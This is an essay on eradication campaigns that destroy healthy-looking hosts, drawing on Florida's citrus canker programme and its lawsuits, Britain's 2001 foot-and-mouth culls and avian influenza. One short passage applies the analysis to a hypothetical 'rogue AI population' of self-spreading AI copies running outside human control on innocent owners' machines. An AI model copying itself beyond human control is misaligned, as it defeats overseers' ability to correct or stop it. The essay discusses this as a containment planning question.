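# Public resistance to destroying healthy hosts in eradication campaigns, and what it implies for eradicating rogue AI

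## Eradication and the owners of healthy hosts

An eradication campaign is an attempt to remove a disease or pest from an area completely, so that people can stop having to control it. Governments have often tried to eradicate crop and livestock diseases by destroying the trees and animals that host them. They destroy many that look healthy as well as those that are visibly sick, because some of the healthy-looking ones carry undetected infections. Some owners resist by suing, refusing entry to inspectors or hiding their trees and animals.

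A family in Miami has an orange tree behind the house. An inspector finds citrus canker, a bacterial disease, on a lime tree down the street but not on the family's tree. The orange tree is a host, meaning a tree or animal on which the disease can live. It is a healthy host because it shows no sign of infection, but the state wants to destroy it because it stands near a tree that does. "Healthy" describes only what the inspector can see, and some healthy hosts turn out to have the disease. The family sells no fruit, so a successful campaign brings it almost nothing, while a commercial grower two counties away gets to keep a business. The family is a bystander, meaning an owner who loses hosts and gains little or nothing from the campaign's success.

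The word "eradication" has a wide and a narrow use. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013), a review of campaigns against infectious diseases, reserves it for the permanent disappearance of an infection from the whole world, and uses "elimination" for disappearance from a single region. Only smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest had been eradicated in this narrow sense by the time of the review. Veterinary officials use the word more widely. The glossary of the *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2022), published by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which sets standards for its member countries, defines eradication as the elimination of a pathogen "from a country or zone". This wider sense fits Florida and Britain, since Florida, for example, was trying to remove canker only from its own territory.

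In either use, the work has an end. The alternative is endemic management, in which the authorities accept that the disease will stay and limit its damage indefinitely through sprays, vaccines or restrictions on movement. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, the online copy of a study from the mid-1990s, Bomford and O'Brien (2020) regard a campaign with no fixed end point as continuing control, whatever its managers call it.

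The standard way to eradicate a livestock disease is stamping out, which means killing every susceptible animal on a premises with a confirmed infection, including those that seem healthy. WOAH's definition also includes disposing of the carcasses and disinfecting the premises, and it allows for killing herds elsewhere that have had contact with the infection. Most disputes are over pre-emptive culls, which kill animals on premises where nobody has found infection.

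### The reproduction number

Whether an infection spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For livestock diseases, it is often more useful to count infected farms than infected animals, because a virus can spread through a whole flock within days. The epidemic then shrinks if each infected farm infects, on average, fewer than one other. *The Transmissibility of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Commercial Poultry* (Garske, Clarke and Ghani, 2007) estimated average R values between 1.1 and 2.4 for four bird flu outbreaks in Italy, the Netherlands and Canada before controls began. *Foot-and-mouth disease reproduction number* (Gunasekera, VanderWaal and colleagues, 2025) found a median R of 1.68 across the studies it reviewed. One analysis of the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 gave a range of 0.8 to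 3.8.

A campaign lowers R by leaving the infection fewer hosts to reach. Suppose the number is R₀ when every host is open to infection, and the campaign puts a proportion p of the hosts out of reach. Then, in the formula that Klepac and colleagues give,

R = R₀ × (1 − p)

and R falls below one once p exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. At an R₀ of 1.68 the campaign has to deal with about 40 percent of the hosts, and at 3.8 with about 74 percent. The formula comes from vaccination, but a dead host is as closed to infection as an immune one. It has a consequence that campaign managers seldom advertise: they do not need every host, and a scattering of refusals may do no harm.

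To eradicate an infection, the authorities have to keep R below one until the last case is gone, which can take a long time. An infection with an R of 0.75 takes about twice as long to die out as one with an R of 0.5. If the authorities relax while a few cases remain, R goes back up and the infection spreads again. Both rinderpest and foot-and-mouth disease came back in places that stopped vaccinating too early.

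The other problem is that the formula assumes hosts mix evenly, whereas refusals cluster. In an invented example, 100 farms are infected. Ninety-five are in districts where control works and R is 0.5, and five are in a valley where the owners turn inspectors away and R is 1.5. Assume no spread between the two areas. After one round of infection the total has dropped to 55, and a minister reading the national figures would conclude that the campaign was working. After three rounds it is about 29, but it then rises to 31 and 41 because most of the remaining infections are in the valley. A few unreachable hosts can therefore undo a campaign that has dealt with nearly all the others. If those hosts are in a pocket with few hosts or little contact with other places, the infection may die out or stay within it.

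Real campaigns do tend to end in such pockets. Klepac and colleagues observe that the last centres of infection are likely to be the hardest to reach, socially as well as geographically. As a vaccination campaign proceeds, refusers make up a growing share of the people it has missed, so each refusal matters more near the end. Owners also have less reason to cooperate, because those who have not seen a case for years have little to fear from the disease but still bear the burden of the measures against it. Polio cases fell by more than 99 percent between 1988 and 2013, at a cost of over $9 billion, but the programme was still not finished.

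Garske and colleagues found that movement bans, stricter hygiene and prompt isolation of infected farms cut R substantially in all four bird flu outbreaks, but it stayed close to one. In the Gelderse Vallei, the densest poultry district in the Netherlands, the first measures of 2003 did not bring R reliably below one, and the epidemic seems to have stopped because the virus ran out of flocks. By the end of the outbreak, the Dutch authorities had culled 30 million birds from 1,255 commercial flocks and about fourteen times as many hobby flocks (17,421).

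### Conditions for success

Biologists who study pests have tried to state in advance when eradication can work. Bomford and O'Brien drew up six criteria, using goat hunts on New Zealand's offshore islands, the English campaign against the coypu (a large South American rodent) and earlier attempts to eradicate human diseases:

1. The campaign removes the pest faster than it can replace its losses, at every density.
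2. No new animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that could breed is at risk of removal.
4. Searchers can detect the animals when few are left.
5. The benefits outweigh the costs by more than continuing control would, after discounting for time.
6. The social and political environment is suitable.

An eradication attempt will fail if it does not meet all of the first three. The others determine whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control.

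The first criterion is hard to meet because each animal takes much more work to find as numbers fall. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers less than 3,000 hectares, hunters needed 1,000 days of work to find and kill the last goat. The hunt took twelve years, during which the survivors learned to avoid people and dogs. For this reason the ecologist John Parkes, quoted by Bomford and O'Brien, warned that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure." The second criterion explains why California has recorded fifteen successful eradications of the same insect, the oriental fruit fly.

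The sixth criterion involves owners, because conflicting goals in the community or legal barriers can frustrate a technically sound campaign. Bomford and O'Brien want laws letting control staff onto private land to be in place beforehand. Their cautionary example is San Clemente Island, off California, where the United States Navy tried to clear feral goats by shooting them from helicopters. A group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to use only nonlethal methods, which did not work.

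Bomford and O'Brien class public support as helpful but not essential. *Start and stop rules in pest eradication*, guidance from the New Zealand institute Landcare Research, lists social acceptability among the necessary conditions, along with killing the pests faster than they breed. The New Zealand classification seems better where the hosts have owners. A feral goat on a remote island has no owner to lock a gate, but a citrus tree behind a locked gate is no longer at risk of removal, so the owner's refusal breaks the third criterion, which is essential. An owner who conceals a flock prevents its detection. A court order that delays removals for months can let the infection spread faster than hosts are removed, which breaks the first criterion too. Even loud opposition may make no difference to the disease if it doesn't affect access, concealment or speed.

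### Three campaigns

Florida's campaign against citrus canker ran from 1995 to 2006. Inspectors found the disease on residential trees near Miami International Airport a year after the state had declared an earlier eradication complete. According to the National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010), a genetic match with bacteria from an earlier outbreak later showed that the declaration had been wrong. The host trees belonged to commercial growers and to homeowners, many of them complete bystanders. Homeowners sued, and in early 1998 the state suspended the removal of healthy trees. When cutting resumed, a wider rule condemned every citrus tree within 1,900 feet of an infected one. Hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 then blew the bacteria across the peninsula. In 2006 the federal and state governments gave up on eradication and began managing the disease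 as endemic.

Britain confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious virus of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, on 20 February 2001, when at least 57 farms already had it. The hosts belonged mainly to livestock farmers, who had more to gain from eradication than a Miami homeowner did, because the outbreak had closed their export markets. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) puts the slaughter at more than six million animals, over four million of them for disease control and the rest because movement bans had left them without pasture or a market. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* counts 2,026 infected farms and another 8,570 that the authorities culled pre-emptively. The most controversial measure was the contiguous cull, which killed livestock on farms next to infected ones, and some farmers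 fought it. The campaign still succeeded. The last case came on 30 September 2001, and Britain regained its disease-free status the following January.

Highly pathogenic avian influenza, the severe form of bird flu, has no single campaign against it and no end in sight. Its hosts range from the flocks of large egg companies to a few hens in a garden. In the United States, it affected 212 million birds between February 2022 and April 2026, according to Antognoli's *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (2026). Of the 205 flocks with confirmed infections in the last three months of that period, 108 were backyard flocks. Governments can clear the virus from a farm, and often from a country's poultry, but wild birds bring it back, so the condition that nothing arrives from outside fails every migration season. WOAH's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report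 88* (2026) lists 7,860 outbreaks in wild birds in the year to September 2026, four times as many as in the year before, along with 1,660 in poultry. Culls continue nonetheless, and in November 2026 the Dutch agriculture ministry ordered the killing of about 90,000 birds at one farm in Friesland, according to Xinhua's *Dutch ministry orders culling of 90,000 birds at broiler farm* (2026).

Owners have resisted all three campaigns, but only Florida abandoned eradication and switched to managing the disease as endemic. This fits poorly with the common claim that resistance forces governments to live with a disease. Even in Florida, it is hard to say how much the homeowners' lawsuits contributed, because of the hurricanes.

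A rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run and spread outside any human's control, could occupy computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. Removing every copy might require owners to give up machines that seemed to work well, including some that held no copy. Owners' resistance changed the result of some earlier eradication campaigns but not others, and comparing them can help show whether refusal would decide the outcome or only make the campaign slower and more expensive.

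## Why campaigns destroy hosts that look healthy

Authorities commonly set a cull radius, the distance around each infected host within which crews destroy every other host, to catch infections that inspectors cannot yet see. A larger radius includes more of these hidden infections but also more uninfected hosts.

### How to choose a radius

The radius has to allow for the latent period, the time between a tree's infection and when it can be detected. Canker bacteria ooze from an infected tree in wet weather, and wind-driven rain carries them to other trees. Gottwald, Graham and Schubert (2002), in *Citrus canker*, put the wait for symptoms at about a week in ideal conditions and 60 days or more in poor ones. In Miami, inspectors could see the disease most easily 107 days after a windy rainstorm. A tree can infect others for most of the latent period. Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues (2015),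 in *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease*, assume that a tree becomes infectious after ten days on average and shows symptoms after 110.

The authorities then add further delays. If inspectors visit every 90 days, a tree with clear symptoms waits 45 days on average for the next visit. In Florida, crews usually took another 60 to 120 days to remove it, because they had to reach the property, obtain permission or a warrant, and leave the owner time to object (Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues, 2009, *Optimal Strategies for the Eradication of Asiatic Citrus Canker*). On these figures, an infected tree could stand for seven to nine months.

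How far the infection gets in that time depends on the dispersal kernel, a curve that describes how the chance of one host infecting another falls with distance. Parnell and colleagues use an exponential curve with a scale of 37 metres, which other researchers had estimated from Miami data. Suppose that trees stand evenly across a district. More of them stand 100 metres from an infected tree than ten metres from it, because the ring is longer. Allowing for that, the share of the tree's direct infections that fall within L metres is

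share = 1 − (1 + L/37) × e^(−L/37)

A radius of 125 feet (38 metres) contains only 28 percent of them. A radius of 175 metres contains 95 percent, and one of 1,900 feet (579 metres) contains practically all.

The answer changes if long jumps are more common. *Risk‐based management of invading plant disease* (Hyatt‐Twynam, Parnell and colleagues, 2017) uses a Cauchy curve with the same scale, which falls much more slowly with distance. If no jump can exceed 3,474 metres, the greatest distance measured in Miami, then about 61 percent of direct infections fall within 1,900 feet and only 8 percent within 125 feet. These percentages are rough, because a Cauchy curve fitted separately would have its own scale. But Cunniffe and colleagues report that the two types of curve fitted the Miami data almost equally well, so the data may be compatible both with the 1,900-foot circle being three times wider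 than it needs to be and with it missing a large minority of new infections.

Parnell and colleagues explain why an intermediate cutting radius can lose the fewest trees. If the radius is small, hidden infections lie outside the circle, and crews follow the disease from street to street, losing more trees at every round. If it is very large, crews needlessly cut down trees beyond the hidden infections.

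### From 125 feet to 1,900

Florida took its original 125-foot rule from Argentina, where researchers had found that canker bacteria travelled up to 32 metres in windy rain. Brazil used a similar distance. There were already signs that canker could spread farther in Florida's weather. In August 1989 a rainstorm carried it from three lemon trees at a rural home into a commercial orange grove, where it started four new clusters between 230 and 810 metres away. In January 1996 a storm with tornadoes crossed the infected part of Miami, and by midsummer the disease had moved six or seven miles northeast. The infected area grew from 14 square miles to 86.

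Argentine orchards were also a doubtful guide to Miami gardens, where the trees differed in variety, age and care. According to the Florida Senate's *Interim Mandatory Review, Citrus Canker Exposed Trees, Section 581.184(1)(b), Florida Statutes* (2004), the state stopped cutting healthy trees on 1 March 1998 so that researchers could find out whether it needed to cut them. Tim Gottwald, a plant pathologist at the US Department of Agriculture, led the work, which began that August.

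His team published it as *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002). The researchers surveyed 18,769 garden trees and recorded each tree's satellite position, variety and size, how badly canker had affected it and where on the tree the infection was. *Addressing the Shaky Legal Foundations of Florida's Fight Against Citrus Canker* (Kamprath, 2005) describes four sites in Miami-Dade County, but the published study covered five, one of them in neighbouring Broward County.

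To reconstruct the spread, the team estimated when each tree was infected. A canker spot on a leaf grows by about a millimetre a month for the first six to eight months, so its size indicates its age. Each burst of the tree's growth also leaves a mark on the twig, so a pathologist can count back to the growth on which the infection began. The team grouped the infected trees by infection date into 30-day periods. For each newly infected tree, they measured the distance to every tree infected earlier and treated the nearest as the source. They repeated this for periods of 60, 90 and 120 days. In the first four 30-day periods, the greatest distance of spread ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres, depending on the site and the period. The disease typically spread outward in a storm, then infected trees in between during lighter rain.

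Choosing the nearest possible source makes the distances too short whenever the bacteria came from farther away, and the researchers presented their figures as minimum estimates. The method could also overstate how far windblown rain spreads the bacteria. If a gardener's tools brought the infection from another district, the method still matched the tree to the nearest infected one in the study area, even though rain had not carried the bacteria between them. Cunniffe and colleagues note that later models could fit the data only if they allowed for infection steadily arriving from outside the sites.

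A group of scientists, regulators and citrus producers examined the study's preliminary results and chose 1,900 feet as a distance that would, in the words of Gottwald and his co-authors, "encompass the majority of newly infected trees" within 30 days of an earlier infection. A state task force then endorsed it unanimously. Florida adopted the rule in 2000, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2002.

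Officials usually justified the 1,900-foot distance with a figure of 95 percent, but its meaning varied. A Florida Senate bill analysis (2000) put 95 percent of newly infected trees within 1,900 feet of infected ones. The Florida Senate's 2004 review said that "95% of the time, all of the bacteria falls within 1900 feet", which is a much stronger claim. If a tree infects 20 others, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being within that distance, all 20 will be within it only about 36 percent of the time. The 2000 wording is closer to what Gottwald's team measured, and it implies that crews would regularly miss some infections. The Senate acknowledged this in the 2004 review, since it expected inspectors to keep searching beyond that distance.

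The 30-day period also seems too short, because an infected tree might stand for months before a crew removed it. In that time, the trees it infected could infect others. The circle that homeowners thought far too big may therefore have been too small for a slow campaign.

### The trees inside the circle

A circle with a radius of 125 feet covers about 1.1 acres, and one with a radius of 1,900 feet covers about 260 acres. Because area depends on the square of the radius, a roughly 15-fold increase in radius made the area about 230 times larger.

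Surveys in built-up parts of southeast Florida found roughly one citrus tree per 1,000 square metres, according to Parnell and colleagues. At that density the old circle held four or five trees and the new one about 1,050. If 50 of the 1,050 are infected, including those that look healthy, then 1,000 of the trees destroyed, or 95 percent, are uninfected. If 250 are infected, the share is still 76 percent. The actual number of trees in a circle varied a great deal from place to place. *The Last Great Canker War* (Vogel, 2001) gives several dozen for a circle in a neighbourhood and up to 29,000 for one in a commercial grove. Where circles around neighbouring infections overlapped, crews destroyed fewer additional trees for each new detection.

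An uninfected tree that a crew cut down might otherwise have become infected later. Vogel reports that during Gottwald's study the number of infected trees within two square miles rose from one to 1,731. If the area had one citrus tree per 1,000 square metres, that would be about a third of them. The owner of an uninfected tree could fairly object that the state was destroying it because of what might happen, but the risk of infection was substantial.

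The wide circle also let the state manage with fewer inspectors, because they did not have to revisit destroyed trees.

Several scientists Vogel interviewed opposed the campaign without disputing the distances. Jack Whiteside, a retired plant pathologist, and Heinz Wutscher, a retired horticulturist, thought growers could control canker with copper sprays. Dean Gabriel, a plant pathologist at the University of Florida, supported the 1,900-foot rule but called eradication a "pretty primitive business". Gottwald himself had once concluded that the infection was too widespread to wipe out, and had told the industry so. Lime growers complained that the state had cleared their groves under the rule while granting exceptions to orange and grapefruit groves farther north. Those exceptions suggested that the distance was less of a biological necessity than officials claimed.

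A trial judge later found the study unreliable, though the Florida Supreme Court upheld the law that rested on it. In The Produce News' *Florida agencies continue resolute fight against canker disease*, a spokeswoman for the state agriculture department responded to one of the homeowners who had sued by saying that other plant pathologists had reviewed the research before publication. That is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but the radius the state should have chosen also depended on how many uninfected trees it was willing to destroy to catch one more infection.

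### Later estimates of the best radius

Researchers have since used the Miami data to work out which radius would have saved the most trees. Cunniffe and colleagues simulated outbreaks among 2,000 trees scattered over a square two kilometres wide. Each outbreak began with two infections, inspectors came every 90 days and crews removed the condemned trees 60 days later. When crews removed only the trees with visible canker, 1,980 trees were lost in the typical outbreak. When they also removed every tree within 159 metres of those, the total was 132. This is the strongest argument for destroying healthy hosts, because nearly all the trees were lost when crews spared the ones that looked healthy.

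Chance made a large difference when the radius was too small. In two simulations with identical settings and a radius of 75 metres, one outbreak lasted 790 days with 159 trees lost, while the other lasted 4,300 days with 1,743 lost. A cautious official might therefore prefer a circle wider than the one that does best in a typical outbreak, since the extra width sacrifices some trees but a circle slightly too narrow can lose the whole district. The best radius for limiting losses in the worst 5 percent of cases was 194 metres.

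Under other assumptions, the best radius ranged from about 100 to 500 metres. Florida's 579 metres is above that range, but Cunniffe and colleagues do not conclude that it was excessive. They were counting trees lost in one small area, whereas the state also had to worry about the disease escaping to the next. The best radius grew as the researchers gave more weight to escape. Commercial groves are also denser than gardens, so canker spreads faster through them.

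In the simulations, a longer wait between detection and removal also increased both the best removal radius and the number of trees lost. A modest change in the wait mattered more than a modest change in inspectors' ability to spot the disease. The simulated wait was 60 days, while legal challenges in Florida sometimes held up removals for months or years. Owners who delayed removal because they thought the radius was too large therefore strengthened the case for a large one.

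Parnell and colleagues simulated canker outbreaks that began in gardens and could spread to commercial groves, to see whose trees a given removal radius would save. Where gardens and small groves were closely mixed, as in parts of Texas, the best radius was nearly the same for both groups of owners, 300 metres for residential trees and 350 for commercial ones. Where the two were far apart and thinly planted, no radius suited both. Widening it destroyed more garden trees but saved more commercial ones, because canker was less likely to reach the groves. Florida looks more like this landscape, with most of its homes on the coast and most of its groves inland. Its homeowners were right to suspect that the state was sacrificing their trees for somebody else's, even if the radius was the correct one for stopping the disease.

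A fixed removal radius may be the wrong approach in any case. Hyatt‐Twynam and colleagues simulated canker in the Broward study site, which had 1,111 citrus trees in about one square kilometre. They used the Cauchy curve, started with ten scattered infections and assumed that crews removed trees immediately. The best fixed radius was only 31 metres, shorter than the one Florida had abandoned as inadequate, and the campaign still lost 428 trees on average. The best radius can therefore change greatly with the assumptions. The result does not vindicate Florida's old rule, because the simulation ignored both spread to other districts and the delays of a real campaign.

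Hyatt‐Twynam and colleagues then ranked the healthy-looking trees by the chance that each was infected and the number of others it would infect if it were. Removing the most dangerous trees first reduced the average loss to 326 trees, 24 percent fewer than with the fixed circle. But owners would find it hard to see why a crew had taken their tree and left the one next door. The researchers also tested a compromise in which each tree has its own radius, which the authorities can publish in advance. It reduced the loss by about 10 percent. Both methods need good estimates of how the disease spreads, and when the estimates were bad enough, the ranking did worse than the fixed circle.

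### Britain's contiguous cull

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads much faster than canker, and infected animals can pass it on before they show signs. In 2001 British officials began with traditional methods: they banned livestock movements, slaughtered livestock on infected farms, and traced and assessed farms that had dangerous contact with them. They then added two measures that Thrusfield's *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making* describes as novel. In some regions they killed all sheep within three kilometres of an infected farm, an area about 27 times that of Florida's circle. They also introduced the contiguous cull, which automatically killed livestock on farms neighbouring infected ones.

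The justification came from mathematical models. Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson of Imperial College London fitted theirs to data from the first two months of the epidemic. It predicted that faster slaughter on infected farms would slow the spread, but that rapid control would also require culling or vaccinating animals in a ring around those farms, and that culling would be more effective. Matt Keeling and his colleagues simulated each farm in the country, using its location and its numbers of cattle and sheep, and also found value in culling around infected farms. In late March the government set a target of slaughtering animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. These deadlines left vets little time to examine the neighbouring animals and wait.

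Many vets thought this was a mistake. Thrusfield, a veterinary epidemiologist, argues that the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate counts of livestock, and made improbable assumptions about the amount of virus that infected herds and flocks give off. According to a House of Lords speech recorded in Hansard (2002), Alex Donaldson of the Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright had found that infected sheep could not spread the virus through the air for more than 100 metres. If so, a shared boundary was little evidence of risk when the flocks stood at opposite ends of two large farms. Another speaker said that of the 650,000 animals slaughtered in Scotland, 77 percent were killed in the three-kilometre cull and 20 percent in the contiguous cull.

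Nobody knows how many of the neighbouring farms were infected. Farmers Weekly's *Contiguous culling discord* (2001) reported that officials took no blood tests before slaughter, so they never established how effective the cull was. In Devon there were about three contiguous farms for each confirmed case, and Dick Sibley, the president of the British Cattle Veterinary Association, complained that officials there defined "contiguous" to suit themselves. He wanted vets to assess the risk on each farm. David Richardson, a farmer who lost 1,800 sheep and 300 cattle, thought that his animals would have caught the disease anyway and that the cull had stopped it spreading locally.

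Blood tests after the epidemic found antibodies in only a small number of animals in very few flocks. Thrusfield takes this to suggest that the disease may die out by itself among sheep on open grazing. The result is weaker evidence about the cull, because only flocks that the cull had spared could be tested. There may have been little hidden infection to begin with, or the slaughter may have removed it.

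The missing figure matters because of how it combines with the state of the epidemic. Let q be the share of culled neighbours that are infected, and R the number of farms that each would infect under the other control measures alone. If R is below one, the later infections that start from one farm add up to R/(1 − R). On average, killing the livestock on one neighbouring farm then prevents q × R/(1 − R) infections elsewhere, at a cost of 1 − q uninfected farms. The gain and the cost are equal when

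R = 1 − q

If one neighbour in ten is infected, the cull saves more farms than it needlessly destroys only if R would otherwise have been above 0.9. If one in three is infected, the threshold falls to about 0.67. The calculation overstates the cull's benefit by assuming that slaughter always comes before an infected neighbour has spread the disease, but understates it by ignoring the protection other farms gain when fewer animals are left to infect. If R is above one, even a wasteful cull can be worthwhile.

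The other part of the dispute is whether R had already fallen below one. In a 2006 critique, Paul Kitching, Thrusfield and Nick Taylor accused the government of basing the slaughter on untested models. Reported cases peaked around the end of March, as the contiguous cull was getting under way. Farms report the disease some days after catching it, so infections must have peaked earlier. Critics of the cull take this timing to suggest that the movement ban and quicker slaughter on infected farms had already put the epidemic into decline. But the peak shows only that R had fallen below one, not how far, and with R just under one the epidemic could have lasted many more months.

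In 2009, Michael Tildesley, Keeling and others ran new simulations and found that culling contiguous farms reduced the total number of farms that lost livestock, including those lost to the cull itself. They also found that officials in 2001 had tended to cull the lowest-risk neighbours first, and that the policy would have helped even so. These findings answer the charge that the cull must have wasted more farms than it saved, but only for readers who trust the simulated spread between neighbours. The critics objected mainly to that part of the models, and nobody can check it independently without tests from the slaughtered herds.

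## Stopping a cull in court: the Florida canker lawsuits

Florida homeowners and their local governments fought the canker programme in court for years and lost nearly every appeal. Their lawsuits still kept crews away from healthy trees for long periods, because a judge can grant an injunction (an order forbidding an act) well before a higher court decides whether the act is lawful.

### The halt of 1998

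After inspectors found canker near Miami's airport in 1995, crews could spare a nearby healthy tree from removal by "buckhorning" it, or cutting off everything green above the ground. Infection stayed too high, so from late 1996 crews had to remove the trees entirely. Lawsuits began almost as soon as crews cut down the first trees, according to *The Legal Basis for Regulatory Control of Invasive Citrus Pests in Florida* (Adams, Keenan and colleagues, 2007).

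Accounts differ on why the state stopped cutting healthy trees in early 1998. The National Research Council says a judge halted removals in response to lawsuits from homeowners, who objected to losing uninfected trees without evidence that such trees could spread the disease. The Florida Senate says the state paused for research, which residents had requested, and mentions no judge. The Florida Supreme Court's later history of the programme does not mention a court order from 1998 either. Both accounts could be true, since a defeat in court would have given officials a good reason to look for better evidence, but this is the least certain case of a court stopping the programme.

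The length of the pause is also uncertain. The National Research Council describes a 12-month study period, but the 1,900-foot policy that resulted from it did not take effect until 1 January 2000, 22 months after the pause began.

### Orders on the front door

In September 2000 the state's Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services began giving owners immediate final orders, which are agency decisions that take effect without a hearing. Officials handed each order to the owner or fixed it to the front door. At the end of the month the Department issued an emergency rule to speed up the procedure, saying that recent storms had carried canker closer to the main citrus areas.

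An owner could challenge an order only in a district court of appeal. Such courts normally review evidence gathered by a lower court, but here no lower court had gathered any. The owners' objections appear in a complaint among the papers of the Town of Southwest Ranches (2000), a small Broward County municipality that joined the suit. The plaintiffs alleged that the emergency rule had abolished the owners' right to see the inspection report and map. They also alleged that orders often arrived less than five days before the crew, that inspectors misidentified infected trees and mismeasured the 1,900 feet, and that the Department then destroyed the evidence that could have proved it wrong.

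The Florida Legislature's *Adoption of rules; citrus canker eradication; voluntary destruction agreements* (2003) later gave the owner ten days from delivery to request and obtain a stay, meaning a court order suspending the removal. On that wording, an owner who applied on the ninth day needed an answer by the tenth. The Department also had to tell the owner where the infected tree stood, how far away it was and what the laboratory had found.

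Posting an order on a door counted as delivery, whether or not the owner read it. Carolyn Seligman of Margate testified that she learned her trees would be removed when two men came to do it. The Department said it had posted an order, and she conceded she might have thrown it away without realising what it was.

Owners who appealed in time had few grounds to argue. Elizabeth and Frank Meszaros contended that their trees posed an acceptable risk, but Pleus (2003) explained in *Meszaros v. Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services* that the court could consider only whether the order was "lawfully entered" and "not defective". Judges also rejected Claire Zuckerman's appeal in *Zuckerman v. Florida Department of Agriculture* (2001) and Robert Harvey's in *Harvey v. Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services* (2003). Owners who wanted to contest the 1,900-foot radius itself had to challenge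 the whole programme, which was expensive.

### Why local governments joined

On 27 October 2000 the city of Pompano Beach, six other municipalities, Broward County and 16 residents sued the Department to stop the programme. They argued that destroying healthy trees was a taking, meaning a seizure or destruction of private property for which the government owes compensation. They also argued that it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure and of protection from arbitrary laws. They said that the 1,900-foot distance had no scientific support, that canker was a largely cosmetic disease, and that the state had ignored milder methods such as spraying.

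The local governments owned citrus trees themselves and claimed a duty to protect their residents' welfare. They could also afford the case. According to the complaint, which sought to represent several thousand Broward owners, the local governments had lawyers, engineers, scientists and thousands of employees who could gather information. Joining cost a small town little. The attorney for Southwest Ranches noted an understanding that any financial contribution would be voluntary, and two weeks after the suit began, the council approved his decision to join. Politics probably helped too, since many suburban voters had a citrus tree in the garden and few grew citrus for a living.

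Some residents were unusually persistent. Jack and Patty Haire, a retired couple in suburban Broward, represented themselves in the first appeal, and the case that eventually reached the Florida Supreme Court is named after them.

On 17 November 2000 the Broward trial judge forbade the Department to cut down healthy trees. One of his main reasons was that the Department had not followed the state's procedure for making rules. Crews could still remove trees with visible canker, but Florida's *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2006) described the programme as "nearly halted".

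The injunction lasted about seven months. The Department had argued from the start that the plaintiffs should have gone first to an administrative law judge, an official who hears challenges to agencies' rules, but the trial judge thought this would take too long. In *Florida Dept. of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. City of Pompano Beach* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal sided with the Department and ordered the suit dismissed. It first ruled in June 2001 and issued a clarified opinion on 11 July. The ruling did not resolve the scientific dispute.

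The plaintiffs then took the route the appeal court had prescribed, and won. Kamprath reports that in August 2001 an administrative law judge found the Department's rules too vague, and that the Department had to start a formal rule-making process. The *Palm Beach Post* reported at the time that trees without symptoms were temporarily safe, possibly for several months. When the Department proposed a new rule, local governments and residents challenged that too, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal's decision in *Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*.

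### Searches without a warrant

A separate dispute in Miami-Dade County concerned inspectors' access to gardens. A state law let them "enter into or upon any place" to look for plant pests, without mentioning a warrant. Miami-Dade County and the city of North Miami sued because another law obliged county sheriffs to help the inspectors get in, and the city might have to lend the county its police. They feared that the owners could sue them for trespass and civil rights violations if the searches were unconstitutional.

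A trial judge agreed that inspectors needed a warrant when an owner refused consent, and issued two injunctions against the programme. The judge added that the Department would have no trouble showing probable cause, the reasonable grounds that a warrant requires. But when the Department applied for a warrant, a trial court refused, ruling that no statute allowed one for canker inspections.

On 20 July 2001 the appeal court lifted both injunctions. *Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Miami-Dade County* (Green, 2001) held that the county and city lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because public bodies must presume that the laws they carry out are valid and because protection from unreasonable searches belongs to the person searched. Fear of being sued did not give them standing. The court also set aside the refusal of the warrant (*Florida Department of Agriculture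 & Consumer Services v. Miami-Dade County*, 2001). Judge Cope observed that a homeowner would have had standing to make the same argument, and he expected one to do so. He thought the Department already had the power to obtain warrants.

### The 2002 law and the trial judge's answer

In 2002, while the administrative challenge was still under way, the legislature wrote the 1,900-foot distance into law. This made much of the challenge irrelevant, because the radius no longer depended on whether the Department had made its rule properly. The law also allowed a judge to issue one search warrant covering a whole county.

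The plaintiffs amended their complaint to challenge the new law. After a ten-day hearing, the Broward judge who had granted the 2000 injunction ruled for them again in May 2002. He declared the law unconstitutional and called the science behind the radius unsound. He held that healthy trees had value and that the state could not destroy them without full compensation. He also barred the Department from entering private property anywhere in Florida without a valid warrant. A warrant could not cover a whole county, and a law enforcement officer had to carry it out.

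The Department responded by asking for warrants to search 7,402 properties in a single township. It had already surveyed 2,350 properties there and found infected trees on 47, or 2 percent. The low rate helps explain the dispute. To the Department, it meant inspecting thousands of gardens to find the few with infected trees, while an owner could object that 49 of every 50 searches would find nothing.

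A different trial judge agreed to issue warrants, but only for destroying infected trees. The Department also had to apply separately for each property, and the judge had to sign each warrant by hand. These clerical conditions mattered a great deal because there were thousands of gardens to search.

### Haire v. Florida

The state won most of its appeal on 15 January 2003. In *Florida Dept. of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Haire* (2003), the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the 1,900-foot law and removed the conditions on warrants. But it agreed with the trial judge that county-wide warrants violated the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches.

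The owners took the case to the Florida Supreme Court, joined by Brooks Tropicals, a commercial fruit company. Lawyers for two counties and four municipalities appeared on the homeowners' side. At the hearing (transcript in WFSU's *John M. Haire v. Florida Dep't of Agric*), the owners' lawyer did not dispute the removal of infected trees, but he objected to the repeated searches of people's gardens and the loss of the other trees inside the circle.

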